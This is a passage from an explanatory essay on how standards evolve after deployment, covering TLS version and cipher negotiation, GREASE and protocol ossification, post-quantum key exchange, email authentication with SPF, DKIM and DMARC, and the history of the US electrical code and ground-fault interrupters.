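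A company could therefore move from passwords to certificates by changing its server and its laptops, without touching the access points. In 2003, researchers broke LEAP, an early password method from Cisco, and customers could switch to another method in the same way. EAP has worked with WEP, WPA and every later generation of Wi-Fi encryption. In the terms used earlier, EAP is an interface standard, and WEP's cipher was a mechanism standard.

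But EAP's openness to new methods also let vendors introduce poor ones, such as LEAP. Most homes never used EAP because they had no authentication server, and stayed with one shared password.

### How TLS chooses a cipher

A TLS connection begins with a handshake. The browser sends a list of the ciphers it supports, each identified by a number, and the server picks one. The server also proves its identity, usually with an X.509 certificate. Near the end, both sides check a code computed from all the handshake messages to detect whether an attacker changed the list in transit.

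This made RC4 much easier to remove from the web than from Wi-Fi. The IETF banned it from TLS in 2015, and the main browsers dropped it the next year. Most servers already supported another cipher, so most users noticed nothing. Although the replacement cost R was low, the decision to replace RC4 came slowly. Cryptographers had known about its weaknesses since 2001.

Negotiation could have caused the same problem as in OSI, where two products could both follow the standard but have no options in common. TLS avoids this by requiring every general-purpose implementation to include a few specific algorithms.

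Agreeing on a version of TLS was harder than agreeing on a cipher. *Why TLS 1.3 isn't in browsers yet* (Sullivan, 2017) describes a simple original rule, in which the browser sent the number of the newest version it supported and the server replied with the newest version they had in common. Because TLS grew out of Netscape's SSL 3.0, TLS 1.0 had the number 3.1 and TLS 1.2 had 3.3. A server that supported only TLS 1.0 should have answered 3.1 when it received 3.3, but some servers disconnected instead.

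Nobody had noticed this fault while TLS 1.0 was the newest version. When browser makers introduced TLS 1.2, they could break the affected websites, wait for the owners to fix them, or retry with an older version whenever a connection failed. Most chose to retry, going down to SSL 3.0 if necessary.

An attacker on the network can easily make a connection fail, and the browser can't distinguish an attack from a faulty server. The check at the end of the handshake doesn't help, because each retry is a new handshake in which the browser offers only older protocol versions. In October 2014 Bodo Möller published POODLE, a flaw in SSL 3.0 that lets an attacker on the network path decrypt information. Very few connections used SSL 3.0 by then, but attackers could use the retries to force most of the web's users onto it, which Sullivan says turned the flaw "from a curiosity into a serious issue".

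Browser makers quickly removed SSL 3.0. A few months before POODLE, Möller and Adam Langley had proposed a marker that browsers would add when retrying a connection. A server that receives the marker and supports a newer version than the one offered closes the connection. The marker works only if both the browser and the server have been updated. Firefox stopped the risky retries in 2015 and Chrome in 2016, once the owners of most faulty servers had fixed them.

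### Why TLS 1.3 looks like TLS 1.2

By then engineers were designing TLS 1.3, the largest revision in the protocol's history, and their drafts gave it the version number 3.4. Internet scans in 2016 found that more than 3 per cent of servers disconnected when they received that number, the same failure as before.

David Benjamin proposed leaving the old version field at 3.3, the number for TLS 1.2, and putting the real list of versions in an extension, an optional labelled field. Servers already ignored extensions they didn't recognise, so an older server would skip the list and use TLS 1.2. This solved most of the problem with servers.

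In February 2017, Chrome and Firefox turned on TLS 1.3 for some users, and far more connections failed than the browsers' makers had expected. For some people, TLS 1.3 failed on every website. The cause was middleboxes, devices that companies and mobile networks place between users and websites to inspect or block traffic. TLS 1.3 had dropped several obsolete fields that had been present since SSL 3.0, and some middleboxes broke the connection when those fields were missing.

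Kyle Nekritz of Facebook suggested making TLS 1.3 look like TLS 1.2 to these devices. The designers restored fields that the new version didn't need, leaving one of them empty. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, later explained that the new handshake imitates one that resumes an earlier session. In older versions of TLS, a resumed session has no visible certificate, so a middlebox doesn't look for one. The failure rates below are calculated from the success rates that Sullivan reports.

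| Trial | TLS 1.2 failures | TLS 1.3 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox to Cloudflare, original design | 2.2% | 3.9% |
| Chrome to Gmail, original design | 1.7% | 7.7% |
| Firefox, disguised as TLS 1.2 | 1.58% | 1.63% |
| Chrome, disguised as TLS 1.2 | 1.4% | 1.2% |

Some connections fail under any protocol, so the useful figure is the difference between the two columns. In Chrome's first trial, the failure rate was six percentage points higher with TLS 1.3. After the change, the rates differed by at most 0.2 points in either browser, and in Chrome TLS 1.3 failed slightly less often.

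Chrome 65 and Firefox 60 then enabled TLS 1.3 for everyone, and the IETF published the standard in August 2018. TLS 1.3's share of connections to Cloudflare's websites rose from 0.06 per cent in December 2017 to between 5 and 6 per cent within months.

Sullivan doesn't put all the blame on middlebox makers. They tested their products against the traffic they could see, and certain fields in that traffic had hardly changed for about twenty years. A mistake in handling future versions breaks nothing until such a version arrives, so developers get no warning. This is ossification, which Langley compares to a hinge that rusts because people rarely open the door.

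Many middleboxes are themselves safety equipment, bought to catch malware or enforce a company's rules. Safety equipment for agents could also block upgrades. If a bank's monitor blocks any approval message with an unfamiliar field, it may block the next, safer version of the message.

### Keeping the hinge from rusting

Benjamin also designed a way to expose such mistakes early. *Applying Generate Random Extensions And Sustain Extensibility (GREASE) to TLS Extensibility* (Benjamin, 2020, RFC 8701) reserves codes that will never mean anything. Sixteen are for cipher lists and sixteen are for fields such as extensions and versions, in a regular pattern from 0A0A to FAFA. A browser adds one or more of these codes to its real options. A correct server ignores them, as it must ignore any code it doesn't know. A faulty server fails at once, while its developers can still fix it easily, instead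 of years later when a real new option appears.

Browsers should choose the codes at random, so that developers can't solve the problem by ignoring one particular value. But if a browser changes the codes on every connection, a retry may succeed by luck and hide the fault. Benjamin suggests a compromise, such as keeping the codes in the same position throughout a browser release. Browsers also shouldn't retry without the codes after a failure, because a broken server would then appear to work.

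The old version field could not have carried such codes, because it gave only the highest version a browser supported. If a browser had sent an invented version 3.9, a later server might have chosen a real version 3.5 that the browser didn't support. With a list, the browser can add a meaningless entry without indicating support for every version below it.

In RFC 9170, *Long-Term Viability of Protocol Extension Mechanisms*, Thomson and Pauly (2021) take the argument beyond TLS. They contend that engineers can count on an extension point, a place where a protocol allows additions, only if people keep using it, however carefully it was designed. For example, when a browser asks for a website by name, TLS allows several types of name, but the IETF only ever standardised domain names. Software handles the field so inconsistently that engineers have given up on adding another type.

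IP's version number also couldn't be used to introduce IPv6 on Ethernet, the usual technology for wired local networks, so engineers had to give IPv6 packets a different label in the Ethernet message around them. Email has been easier to extend because every message depends on labelled header fields, and people keep inventing new ones. Mail software that couldn't skip an unfamiliar header would soon stop working.

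Thomson and Pauly therefore advise designers to have few extension points and to make ordinary traffic depend on them. They also recommend documenting which parts of a protocol will never change, reporting errors instead of silently working around them, and encrypting whatever middleboxes don't need to read. Encryption can't help when, as often happens, the faulty software is at one end of the connection.

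Reviving a neglected extension point is possible but takes a lot of work. Some servers for the Internet's domain name system failed when they received messages using its extension mechanism, so developers made other software retry without it. They later agreed to remove this workaround on a common date in 2019. The mechanism became dependable again, but a small number of servers became unreachable for most users.

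GREASE has worked for some parts of TLS, but Thomson and Pauly write that nobody has proved its value more generally. It tests whether software ignores a meaningless code, which is easier than handling a new feature correctly. A developer can also write software that recognises the reserved codes and rejects all other unfamiliar ones. GREASE also misses faults involving one particular number. In December 2017 Benjamin reported that a software library in some printers had used extension number 40 for an experiment, which TLS 1.3's drafts had given to an essential field. The printers failed with TLS 1.3 until its designers moved the field to number 51.

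### Adding a post-quantum key exchange

Before two computers can encrypt their traffic, they need to agree on a secret key. They usually do this with elliptic-curve mathematics, which a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break. This is already a risk, because an attacker can record traffic today and decrypt it later if one is built.

TLS already had a field in which a browser lists the key exchange methods it supports. To add a post-quantum method, engineers needed a new code in that list and software at both ends that supported the method. The code now in general use is 11EC, for X25519MLKEM768, according to Cloudflare's *Post-Quantum Key Agreement*. This method combines a common elliptic-curve exchange, X25519, with the newer ML-KEM, so an attacker has to break both.

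The list also let engineers try methods that might not last. Google ran a first experiment with post-quantum key establishment in 2016 (Ristic, 2026, *Post-quantum key establishment, ten years later*). A second, with Cloudflare in 2019, tried two other algorithms, including SIKE, which researchers broke three years later. The experiment had combined SIKE with an elliptic-curve exchange, so users still had the protection of that exchange. Cloudflare offered draft versions of what became ML-KEM from October 2022 and moved to the final version after NIST standardised the algorithm in 2024.

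Most of this deployment happened before the IETF finished its standards for the method, the last of which appeared in August 2026. Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) reported that more than half of the traffic from people, rather than automated programs, was using post-quantum encryption by late October 2025. Early deployment did little damage because servers could still choose the older method and engineers could abandon a draft code such as 6399 without changing the rest of TLS.

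By December 2026 the share had reached 73 per cent of human connections to Cloudflare, according to GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026). That figure covers only the connection between a visitor and Cloudflare. Cloudflare often makes a second connection to the website's own server (the origin server), and far fewer of those servers are ready. *Automatic Key Exchange*, by Ahmad, Jamal and Krivit, puts the proportion at 12.8 per cent in September 2026, up from 0.5 per cent in 2023.

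These percentages can't simply be subtracted. GeekRadar's *Cloudflare has two post-quantum charts. Only one counts requests* (2026) points out that the visitor figure counts requests, so busy sites weigh more, while the origin figure counts each server once. The gap still makes sense, because a few companies can update most of the world's browsers automatically, while servers belong to millions of owners who update on their own schedules.

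Engineers ran into ossification even here. To save time, a TLS 1.3 browser predicts which key exchange the server will choose and sends the data for it in the first message. The new method needs 1,216 bytes instead of X25519's 32, enough to push the message into a second packet. The TLS standard allows this, but some servers and middleboxes had only ever received first messages that fitted into one packet. In an earlier Cloudflare study, about 0.34 per cent of the origin servers scanned failed when the first message carried the new method's data.

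To be safe, Cloudflare at first sent the older method's data and only listed the new one. A server could request the new method, but that required another round trip. In September 2026 the company began testing each server in advance and starting with the best method that worked. Among the servers it had scanned, the share of connections needing the extra round trip fell from about 52 per cent to 3.7 per cent.

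A list of options can also accommodate people who disagree. Most of the engineers Ristic knows prefer the combined method because ML-KEM is still fairly new, but the US National Security Agency wants ML-KEM alone. Some browsers already support both, with the combined method first. The IETF's TLS group has argued at length over whether to publish a specification for ML-KEM alone, because a published code could give some legitimacy to a less cautious choice.

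### The cost of keeping old options

Every option kept to support old devices can also help an attacker. In 2015 researchers found that many servers still accepted the deliberately weak ciphers that American export rules had required in the 1990s. The rules had long gone, but attackers could trick some browsers into using those ciphers. Three years after the POODLE attack on SSL 3.0, more than 10 per cent of the websites in one survey still supported that version.

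Owners keep old versions because removing them locks some people out. Sullivan estimated in 2017 that a browser without TLS 1.0 would have cut off about 10 per cent of users. The IETF formally retired TLS 1.0 and 1.1 in 2021, 22 years after it published TLS 1.0. In November, NIST (2026) announced plans for new government guidelines that would generally disallow both. They would also change the wording on server support for TLS 1.2 from "should" to "may". The IETF has stopped adding features to TLS 1.2, so the post-quantum methods are available only in TLS 1.3.

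Designers can try to detect when an attacker has downgraded a connection to exploit an older protocol. A server that supports TLS 1.3 but ends up using an older version puts a fixed marker in its reply, and an up-to-date browser that supports TLS 1.3 closes the connection if it sees the marker. In *Intent to Implement and Ship*, Chrome's developers planned a separate switch for this check in case faulty old middleboxes forced them to turn it off for a while.

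Some engineers prefer protocols that don't negotiate ciphers. WireGuard, a protocol for private network connections, uses one fixed set, so attackers have no weaker option to force users onto. If one of those ciphers fails, everyone has to move to a new version of the whole protocol. That tradeoff is reasonable for software that users can update in a few days. WEP was also fixed, but it ran on hardware that many owners could not update, and no second version was ready. TLS 1.3 takes a middle course, keeping negotiation but reducing the hundreds of cipher combinations available in earlier versions to five.

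Downgrade attacks matter again for the next part of the post-quantum transition, which is replacing website certificates. If a server keeps a classical certificate alongside a post-quantum one so that older browsers can still connect, an attacker with a quantum computer could hide the post-quantum offer and forge the classical certificate. Adding post-quantum certificates therefore does not prevent the attack while browsers still trust classical ones, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that organisations must eventually disable the old cryptography. A similar weakness turned up in IPsec, which encrypts traffic between networks. Cloudflare's *Preventing quantum downgrade attacks against IPsec* (2026) describes an extension that makes both ends authenticate the record of their negotiation.

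For connections to origin servers, Ahmad and colleagues plan to find out which servers have post-quantum certificates and then switch off the classical fallback for customers who want strict protection. Browsers have no list of which websites have these certificates. Under one proposal, certificate authorities, the organisations that issue certificates, would add a post-quantum signature to a classical certificate to confirm that the server has no post-quantum one. Ahmad and colleagues expect this to take some time because the authorities and browser makers must agree on it. Cloudflare (2026) has moved its deadline for a complete post-quantum upgrade from 2029 to 2027, but this does not bind the owners of websites that use Cloudflare.

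## Email: authentication added after deployment

Unlike TLS, which at least had a cipher that engineers could replace, Internet mail had no check on the sender, so anyone could send a message in anyone else's name. Work on the remedies now in use began only in 2003, when the Internet already connected more than 100 million computers. These remedies have been fairly effective and required no change to the mail protocol, but they broke some kinds of mail that had worked for decades.

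### What the mail protocol left out

*Simple Mail Transfer Protocol* (Postel, 1982) defines SMTP, which mail servers still use to pass messages to one another. The sending server announces its name and gives a return address for error reports. It then names the recipients and sends the message, which begins with header lines such as "From" and "To". A message therefore carries two sender addresses, like a letter with one on the envelope and another on the notepaper. The receiving server can refuse a recipient it doesn't know, but no step checks either sender address.

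Haverty (2023), in *Design choices in SMTP (custom emails per recipient)*, recalls the familiar trick of posing as anyone by typing a name into the From line. Forgery did little damage at first because, as Crocker (2025) points out in *Why is there (still) spam...?*, a small, closed community can more easily hold its members to account.

By the mid-1990s, bulk mailers had made a business of unwanted email. The essay *We Beat Spam* recounts how CompuServe, an American online service, won a court order against one of them in 1996. But a lawsuit stops only one sender. Mail servers across the network relayed messages for strangers by default, so a sender who lost the use of one server could move to another.

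### Checking a forged message

Suppose a thief wants to send a message that seems to come from accounts@bank.example. The thief owns the domain thief.example and runs a mail server at the IP address 203.0.113.9. Under SMTP alone, the message arrives like any other.

The Sender Policy Framework (SPF) lets a domain's owner list the servers that may send its mail. CircleID's *Sender ID* traces it to the summer of 2003, when Meng Wong, who ran technology at an email company, adapted some earlier proposals and gathered a community around them. The IETF published SPF as an experiment in April 2006 and put it on the standards track in April 2014. The bank publishes its list in the domain name system (DNS). When the thief's server connects and gives a return address at bank.example, the receiving server looks up the list, doesn't find the thief's server address, 203.0.113.9, and records a failure.

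The thief can get around this because SPF covers only the return address. If the thief puts billing@thief.example there and publishes a list for thief.example that includes the server, the message passes, but the reader still sees accounts@bank.example.

DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) adds a digital signature to an email. A history of email presented at AsiaBSDCon (2009) dates Yahoo's original DomainKeys to December 2003 and the DKIM specification to May 2007. The IETF revised the specification in 2011. The bank's server computes the signature from the body and some of the header lines, then adds it as a new header line that also names the signing domain. Receiving servers fetch the matching public key from DNS. The thief has no key for bank.example, but can leave the message unsigned, as many honest senders do, or add a valid signature for thief.example.

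Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC) closes this gap by connecting both checks to the address the reader sees. The receiving server takes the domain from the From line and looks for an SPF or DKIM pass that matches it (Herr and Levine, 2026, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*). Strict matching requires identical domains, while relaxed matching also accepts related ones, such as mail.bank.example for bank.example. The thief's message passed both checks for thief.example and neither for bank.example, so it fails DMARC.

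The bank uses its DMARC record, also in DNS, to request how receiving servers handle messages that fail authentication. The policy "none" means the bank requests no action, "quarantine" usually means the spam folder, and "reject" means refusing the message. The receiving server can choose to do something else.

Receiving servers should also send the bank a report, at least once a day, on the mail that used its name. The report would show the thief's server and perhaps a payroll contractor whose legitimate mail fails because nobody set up its signatures. A careful domain owner starts with the policy "none", fixes the problems the reports reveal, and only then moves to "reject". The owner can therefore test a rule on live mail before anyone enforces it.

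A pass means only that the domain's owner authorised its use. If the thief registers bank-secure.example and sends from there, the message can pass all three checks. Herr and Levine explicitly exclude lookalike domains and misleading display names from DMARC's scope.

The IETF chartered a DMARC working group in August 2014 and published the first specification in March 2015 (Jones, 2025, *IETF Standards and Email Security*). That specification was only informational. DMARC joined the standards track on 20 May 2026, when the IETF published a revised specification and two companion documents on reports. *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026) lists the changes. The IETF now lists DMARC as a Proposed Standard, almost 44 years after SMTP.

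### Why SMTP did not have to change

The additions use interfaces that already existed. Domain owners can publish short text records on any subject in DNS, so these records could hold the server lists, keys and policies. SPF's designers also defined a special DNS record type, but hardly anyone used it, and the 2014 revision dropped it in favour of plain text records.

DKIM adds its signature as a header line, so a server from 1990 can deliver a signed message without recognising the signature. A server that rejects a forgery can also use an existing reply code, 550, which Postel used in 1982 for an unknown mailbox.

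This kept C, the cost of bringing deployed systems into line, low. Domain owners could start at any time without permission, and receiving servers that ignored the new records kept working. DKIM also separated its interface from its mechanism. Each signature names the algorithm that produced it, so in 2018 the IETF could ban an algorithm that relied on a weak hash function without changing the format.

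Email authentication was easy to install, but people had little reason to install it. Receiving servers could hardly refuse unauthenticated mail while so much legitimate mail lacked authentication, so early adopters got limited protection.

### From voluntary to compulsory

Voluntary adoption was slow. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025) reports that only 56.5 per cent of 12 million domains had an SPF record in a scan made before the large mailbox providers tightened their rules. SPF was by then about two decades old, and it is the simplest of the three to set up.

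Adoption was much faster where an authority could require it. In 2017 the US government ordered civilian federal agencies to install all three and to reach the "reject" policy within a year. Their use of DMARC rose from about 14 per cent to over 91 per cent within 18 months, according to *The Coverage Gap* (2026).

Nobody has the authority to require authentication across all of email, but a few companies run so many mailboxes that senders can't ignore their conditions. In 2022 Google began requiring some form of authentication for mail sent to Gmail. The number of unauthenticated messages that users received then fell by 75 per cent, according to Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*.

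Google and Yahoo introduced stricter rules for bulk senders in February 2024. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* applies them to anyone who sends 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts. These senders need SPF, DKIM and a DMARC record, and their marketing mail must offer one-click unsubscribe. Google phased in enforcement and accepted a DMARC policy of "none". Microsoft began enforcing its own rules in May 2025, according to Satish M's guide for marketers, *Bulk Sender Rules in Late 2026* (2026). In November 2025, Google stepped up its rejections of mail that broke its rules.

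Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* reports Google's finding that Gmail users received 65 per cent fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a drop of 265 billion. If both figures compare 2024 with 2023, the total fell from about 408 billion (265 ÷ 0.65) to about 143 billion. Google also counted 50 per cent more bulk senders following good security practice.

These numbers measure fraud only indirectly. The count falls just as much when a legitimate newsletter adds a signature as when Gmail blocks a forgery, and spammers can authenticate mail from their own domains.

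Far fewer domains ask receiving servers to act when a message fails the check. DMARCguard, a company that sells DMARC tools, examined about 5.5 million domains for *DMARC Adoption 2026*. It found a DMARC record on 30.4 per cent of them, but a policy of "quarantine" or "reject" on only 12.8 per cent. About 58 per cent of the domains with a record therefore request no action. The large providers' rules probably contributed, since a record with the policy "none" is enough to comply.

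### What broke

SPF and DKIM both assume that a message travels from the sender's servers to the recipient's without alteration. Mail often doesn't.

| Message showing a bank.example address | SPF | DKIM | DMARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine, sent directly | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Genuine, forwarded unchanged by a university | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Genuine, altered by a mailing list | Pass for the list's domain | Fail | Fail |
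| Forged, signed as thief.example | Pass for thief.example | Pass for thief.example | Fail |

In the second row, a customer has given the bank an address at their former university, which forwards mail to the customer's current mailbox. The university's server isn't on the bank's SPF list, but the bank's signature normally survives forwarding. Herr and Levine therefore forbid domains with a "reject" policy from relying on SPF alone.

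Mailing lists are harder to accommodate because many add a footer or a subject-line tag, and either can invalidate the author's signature. *Email explained from first principles* (Varshavchik, 2021) quotes John Levine, an editor of the new DMARC specification, as saying that lists had been editing messages for 40 years, since long before DKIM or DMARC.

The failure can also hurt people who did nothing to cause it. Suppose Ana's mail provider has a "reject" policy and Ana posts to a list that Ben reads. Ben's provider refuses the list's copy of her message. After enough refusals, the list software treats Ben's address as invalid and unsubscribes him.

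Large consumer mail services began publishing "reject" policies more than ten years ago. List software has since adopted workarounds, such as replacing bob@example.com in the From line with bob=example.com@user.somelist.example. The message then passes the DMARC check, but the From line, which DMARC was meant to protect, no longer shows the author's address. The network engineer Randy Bush complained about such alterations on a mailing list for network operators. Bush (2025) removed the ordinary header lines and the text from one message and found 5,224 characters left. Many of them were there to authenticate servers along the path, but Bush wanted to know who had written the message and whether anyone had changed it.

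The new specification tells receiving servers not to reject a message solely because the domain's policy is "reject", and tells domains whose users might post to mailing lists not to publish that policy. Herr and Levine concede that few receiving servers make any allowance for lists, and that their own advice is unlikely to change this. ARC, a technical fix that engineers finished in 2019, is not widely used. Its proposed successor, DKIM2, was still a set of Internet-Drafts (the IETF's working documents) in late November 2026, according to Suped's *IETF publishes first working group draft for DKIM2 DNS records* (2026).

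Small senders can't rely on the threshold of 5,000 messages to determine whether they must comply. It isn't part of any IETF standard, and Google can change it for its own mailboxes at any time. Mailgun, a company that sends email for businesses, reports the view of Yahoo's Marcel Becker that any organisation regularly sending mass messages should consider itself a bulk sender. In Mailgun's survey, 36.9 per cent of senders were not familiar with the 2024 rules. Someone who runs a private mail server can also set up SPF, DKIM and DMARC correctly and still have their messages sent to spam, because the standard leaves the final decision to the receiving server.

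### Should SMTP have required authentication in 1982?

Thomas (1974), in *On the Problem of Signature Authentication for Network Mail*, had already considered how a reader could be certain that the name in the From line was authentic. Thomas rejected passwords, partly because a network of N hosts would need N × N of them. That would have meant 40,000 passwords for the 200 or so hosts of 1982 and a trillion for the million computers of 1992.

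Thomas proposed instead that each host reserve a particular socket, a numbered end point for connections, for mail programs it trusted. The receiving host would mark mail from that socket as authentic, and readers would judge how well the sending host controlled its users. A member of SPF's discussion list later came across the note and posted it under the title *Back to the future (email path authentication in 1975)* (2005).

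The scheme would have taken little work in 1982, but it relied on a trustworthy administrator at every host. Once people had their own networked computers, a thief could have sent mail from the reserved socket. Relaying mail between networks, which Postel called an important feature of SMTP, would also have been a problem because the final host would have seen only the last relay's socket. SPF has the same weakness when mail is forwarded.

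Digital signatures would have been stronger, but they were hardly ready. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman had proposed them in 1976, and *On Digital Signatures* (Saltzer, 1977) listed ways they fell short of handwritten ones. Lance Fortnow, who wrote an email system for Cornell University in the early 1980s, recalled on the blog Computational Complexity (2018) that they were "just a theory back then". He thought encryption's demands on computing time and bandwidth would have halted email's progress.

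Senders also had nowhere convenient to publish the keys, because the first DNS specifications appeared only in November 1983. A key short enough for the computers of 1982 would probably have become breakable, so a signature rule in SMTP might well have proved insecure, as WEP did. Researchers broke a 512-bit key for RSA, the best-known signature method, in 1999.

A more demanding protocol could also have slowed the spread of email. Haverty belonged to a group that wanted a richer protocol, MTP, as part of a plan for office automation that included notarisation and proof of sending. In *SMTP History*, Haverty (2022) remembers SMTP as the simple interim step that every ARPANET host had to implement and could find time for, and is "still waiting for MTP".

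Engineers who remember the period give different reasons for leaving out authentication. Paul Vixie, who later helped build the first shared blocklist against spam, argued that everyone who could connect at the time was trustworthy. Crocker (2016), in *what is and isn't the web*, replied that email had the same level of authentication as telephone calls and post, "namely none".

Later attempts to let people sign and encrypt their own mail offer some evidence about what a stricter rule would have involved. Linn (1988), in *Privacy Enhancement for Internet Electronic Mail*, proposed one such system, and PGP followed in 1991. Neither became common for ordinary mail. Crocker (2026), in *Meta*, blames designs that people find hard to use and the difficulty of managing keys. Because both systems were optional, they don't show what an order from ARPA would have achieved, but an order would not have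 made the keys easier to manage.

Leaving authentication out in 1982 was therefore probably the right choice. The delay after about 1995 is harder to defend. By then bulk mail was becoming a serious nuisance, and Netscape's browser was already checking digital signatures on websites' certificates. The RSA patent, which expired in 2000, and American export rules, which were relaxed that year, may explain some of the wait for DKIM. They can't explain the wait for SPF, which needs no cryptography, only DNS and a list of IP addresses. An SPF standard in 1995 would still have had problems with forwarded mail, but engineers would have had far fewer mail servers to convert.

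## The US electrical code and product testing

Electric lighting got safety rules much sooner after its invention than email did. Thomas Edison demonstrated a practical light bulb in 1879, and New York's fire insurers published wiring rules in October 1881, almost a year before Edison opened a public power station in the city. The insurers adopted the rules "subject to future additions". The National Electrical Code, which grew out of them, first appeared in 1897 and is still revised every three years.

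### Fires and competing rules

Insurers acted first because they paid for fire damage. By 1881 one insurer had reported 23 fires in 65 New England textile mills, according to *NEC History*. Arc lamps, which make light with a continuous spark between two carbon rods, were especially dangerous because hot pieces of carbon could fall from them. The Edison Electric Light Co, which sold a different kind of lamp, complained in January 1882 that arc-light fires had "somewhat prejudiced insurance people".

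Jim Lynett, an official of the insurers' national board, reproduced New York's seven rules in a 1950 account, now online as Mike Holt Enterprises' *NEC* (1999). Wires had to have 50 per cent more conductivity than the lamps needed, two coats of insulation, and at least 2½ inches between them, or 8 inches for arc lights. Anyone who wanted electric light had to apply to the insurers and enclose a three-foot sample of the wire. Several rules required only that materials or methods be "approved", so the insurers' inspectors could change what they accepted as they learned more.

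Other insurers and the electricity companies wrote their own rules, and by 1895 the country had five conflicting codes. Delegates from nine national associations, including architects, engineers, insurers and power companies, agreed to draft a single code. They sent it to 1,200 people in the United States and Europe for comment, according to Electrical Contractor's *125 and Counting*.

The result, the National Board of Fire Underwriters' *National Electrical Code* of 1897, was often very specific. A No. 14 copper wire could carry 12 amperes with a rubber covering and 16 with a weatherproof one, because heat slowly spoils rubber. But local inspectors could waive some rules in writing. If a generator's frame was too hard to insulate, for example, the owner could permanently ground it instead. Power stations also had to test their circuits' insulation and keep the results for the inspector,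 an early kind of audit artifact.

### Merrill's laboratory

William Merrill, a young engineer who inspected wiring for Boston's fire insurers, proposed a testing service to decide which products deserved approval, but the insurers turned him down. In 1893 Chicago's insurers hired him to inspect the World's Fair, where builders had run miles of wire close to walls of plaster and jute. Some insurers had considered refusing to cover the fair. They agreed to cover it partly because of Merrill's inspections, according to Underwriters Laboratories' authorised history, *Engineering Progress* (2016).

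The next year Merrill opened a laboratory above a fire patrol station in Chicago. It later became Underwriters Laboratories (UL). Its first report, in March 1894, was on an asbestos paper for insulating wires. Merrill found that the paper didn't burn but rejected it as an insulator. In 1895 the staff completed 75 tests on a budget of $3,000.

One good sample doesn't show that the rest of a factory's output is safe, so in 1906 UL began labelling approved products and sending inspectors to the factories. According to Lytton's *Competitive Third-Party Regulation* (2014), about 50 million products carried the label in 1915 and 500 million in 1922. By then UL depended on fees from the manufacturers whose products it tested, which gave it a reason to be lenient. Lytton cites credit-rating agencies, which gave favourable ratings to mortgage securities that proved worthless, as a warning. But UL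 charged the same fee whether a product passed or failed, and only about half passed. Outside experts with no commercial interest in the products also reviewed the results.

UL could only protect people from the hazards it tested for. Asbestos resists fire, so UL's early work helped make it popular in houses and schools, but nobody was testing what happened to people who breathed it in.

### How a rule reaches a building

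The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a private membership body, took over the code in 1911. According to the National Bureau of Standards, the NFPA was revising the code every two years in 1915. It later switched to a three-year cycle. Volunteers on 18 panels write the text, and members can vote on disputed proposals at an annual meeting. The code has no legal force until a state or city adopts it, with or without changes. Local inspectors then check new wiring against it.

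The code mainly covers how to install equipment, while UL and other bodies write the standards for the equipment itself. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in 1988 that UL normally wouldn't label a product that didn't meet the code, many insurers wouldn't cover a building that broke it, and many contractors and distributors wouldn't use a product that fell outside it.

Insurers were important enforcers because they had to pay when a bad installation destroyed a building. City governments in the late nineteenth century lacked money and experts, and developers fought rules that raised their costs. As Lytton recounts, insurers wrote standards, made coverage conditional on following them, and inspected the buildings themselves. Their power over builders was similar to the power Google and Yahoo later had over bulk email senders.

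*Setting Safety Standards* (Cheit, 1990) compared four pairs of public and private safety standards. Private bodies tended to act early and keep adjusting their standards, while government agencies often waited for a disaster and then wrote a rule they never revised. Four pairs are a small sample, but the two sectors also differed greatly in output. UL had more than 500 published standards in force, while the federal Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) had adopted about a dozen since 1973, and courts had struck down several of those.

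A new edition of the code typically applies only to new buildings and major renovations, as the CPSC explains. This keeps R, the cost of replacing a wrong standard, low, because a code change alone doesn't require anyone to rewire a house. It also means that hazards in older houses can remain for decades.

### Ground-fault interrupters

A tenth of an ampere through the chest can kill, but an ordinary household circuit breaker allows 15 or 20 amperes. If a loose wire touches the metal case of an appliance, someone who holds the case and a water tap can die without the breaker tripping. A ground-fault interrupter compares the current going out on one wire with the current coming back on the other. If they differ by about five thousandths of an ampere, it cuts the power in a fraction of a second.

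Manufacturers first sold the device in 1962, according to *History of GFCI requirements in the NEC*, a list by a retired electrical contractor. A version that fitted inside a circuit breaker followed in about 1968, and one built into a wall outlet in 1972. The code first required protection for underwater pool lights in 1968, then added outdoor outlets in 1973, bathrooms in 1975, garages in 1978 and kitchens in 1987. The panels could therefore learn from six years of sales before setting the first requirement, and from each location before adding the next. The new outlets took the same plugs as the old ones, so nobody had to replace an appliance.

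Even with scheduled revisions, the panels sometimes widened a rule only after people had died. For years members found it hard to weigh the likelihood of an accident against the burden of a wider rule. Eaton, which makes electrical equipment, says that several accidents involving children helped persuade them to widen the rule in the 2020 edition. One child was electrocuted while fetching a pet from behind a clothes dryer. DPNR's *National Electrical 2020 Code Changes* (2022), a notice from the US Virgin Islands, quotes the new wording, which covers outlets of up to 250 volts, the type that large dryers use.

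Deaths have fallen a great deal since the 1970s. The totals below come from *Download the GFCI Code Book*, published by ESFI, an electrical safety foundation, and the product figures come from NEMA (2022), the manufacturers' association. The "other causes" row is the total minus the product figure.

| US electrocutions per year | 1971–1980 | 2011–2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer products | 491 | 41 | −92% |
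| Other causes | 610 | 205 | −66% |
| Total | 1,101 | 246 | −78% |

ESFI and NEMA credit the interrupters with saving thousands of lives. But deaths from other causes, such as contact with power lines, also fell, by two-thirds, and home interrupters can explain little of that decline. If product deaths had fallen only as fast as the others, there would now be about 165 a year (491 × 205/610) instead of 41.

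The difference of 124 deaths a year is a rough estimate of the combined effect of the interrupters and other product changes, such as plastic-bodied and battery-powered tools. It may be too low, because interrupters on building sites also prevented some of the deaths in the "other causes" row. NEMA gives its later period as 2011 to 2022, so the two sources may not cover quite the same years. The interrupters probably saved many lives, since they stop this kind of accident, but the totals can't show how many.

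### Arc-fault interrupters

Arc-fault interrupters are meant to prevent fires caused by sparks from damaged cables or loose connections, which can ignite nearby wood without drawing enough current to trip a breaker. Lee, Trotta and King, in *New Technology for Preventing Residential Electrical Fires*, attributed more than 40,000 fires a year to home wiring systems.

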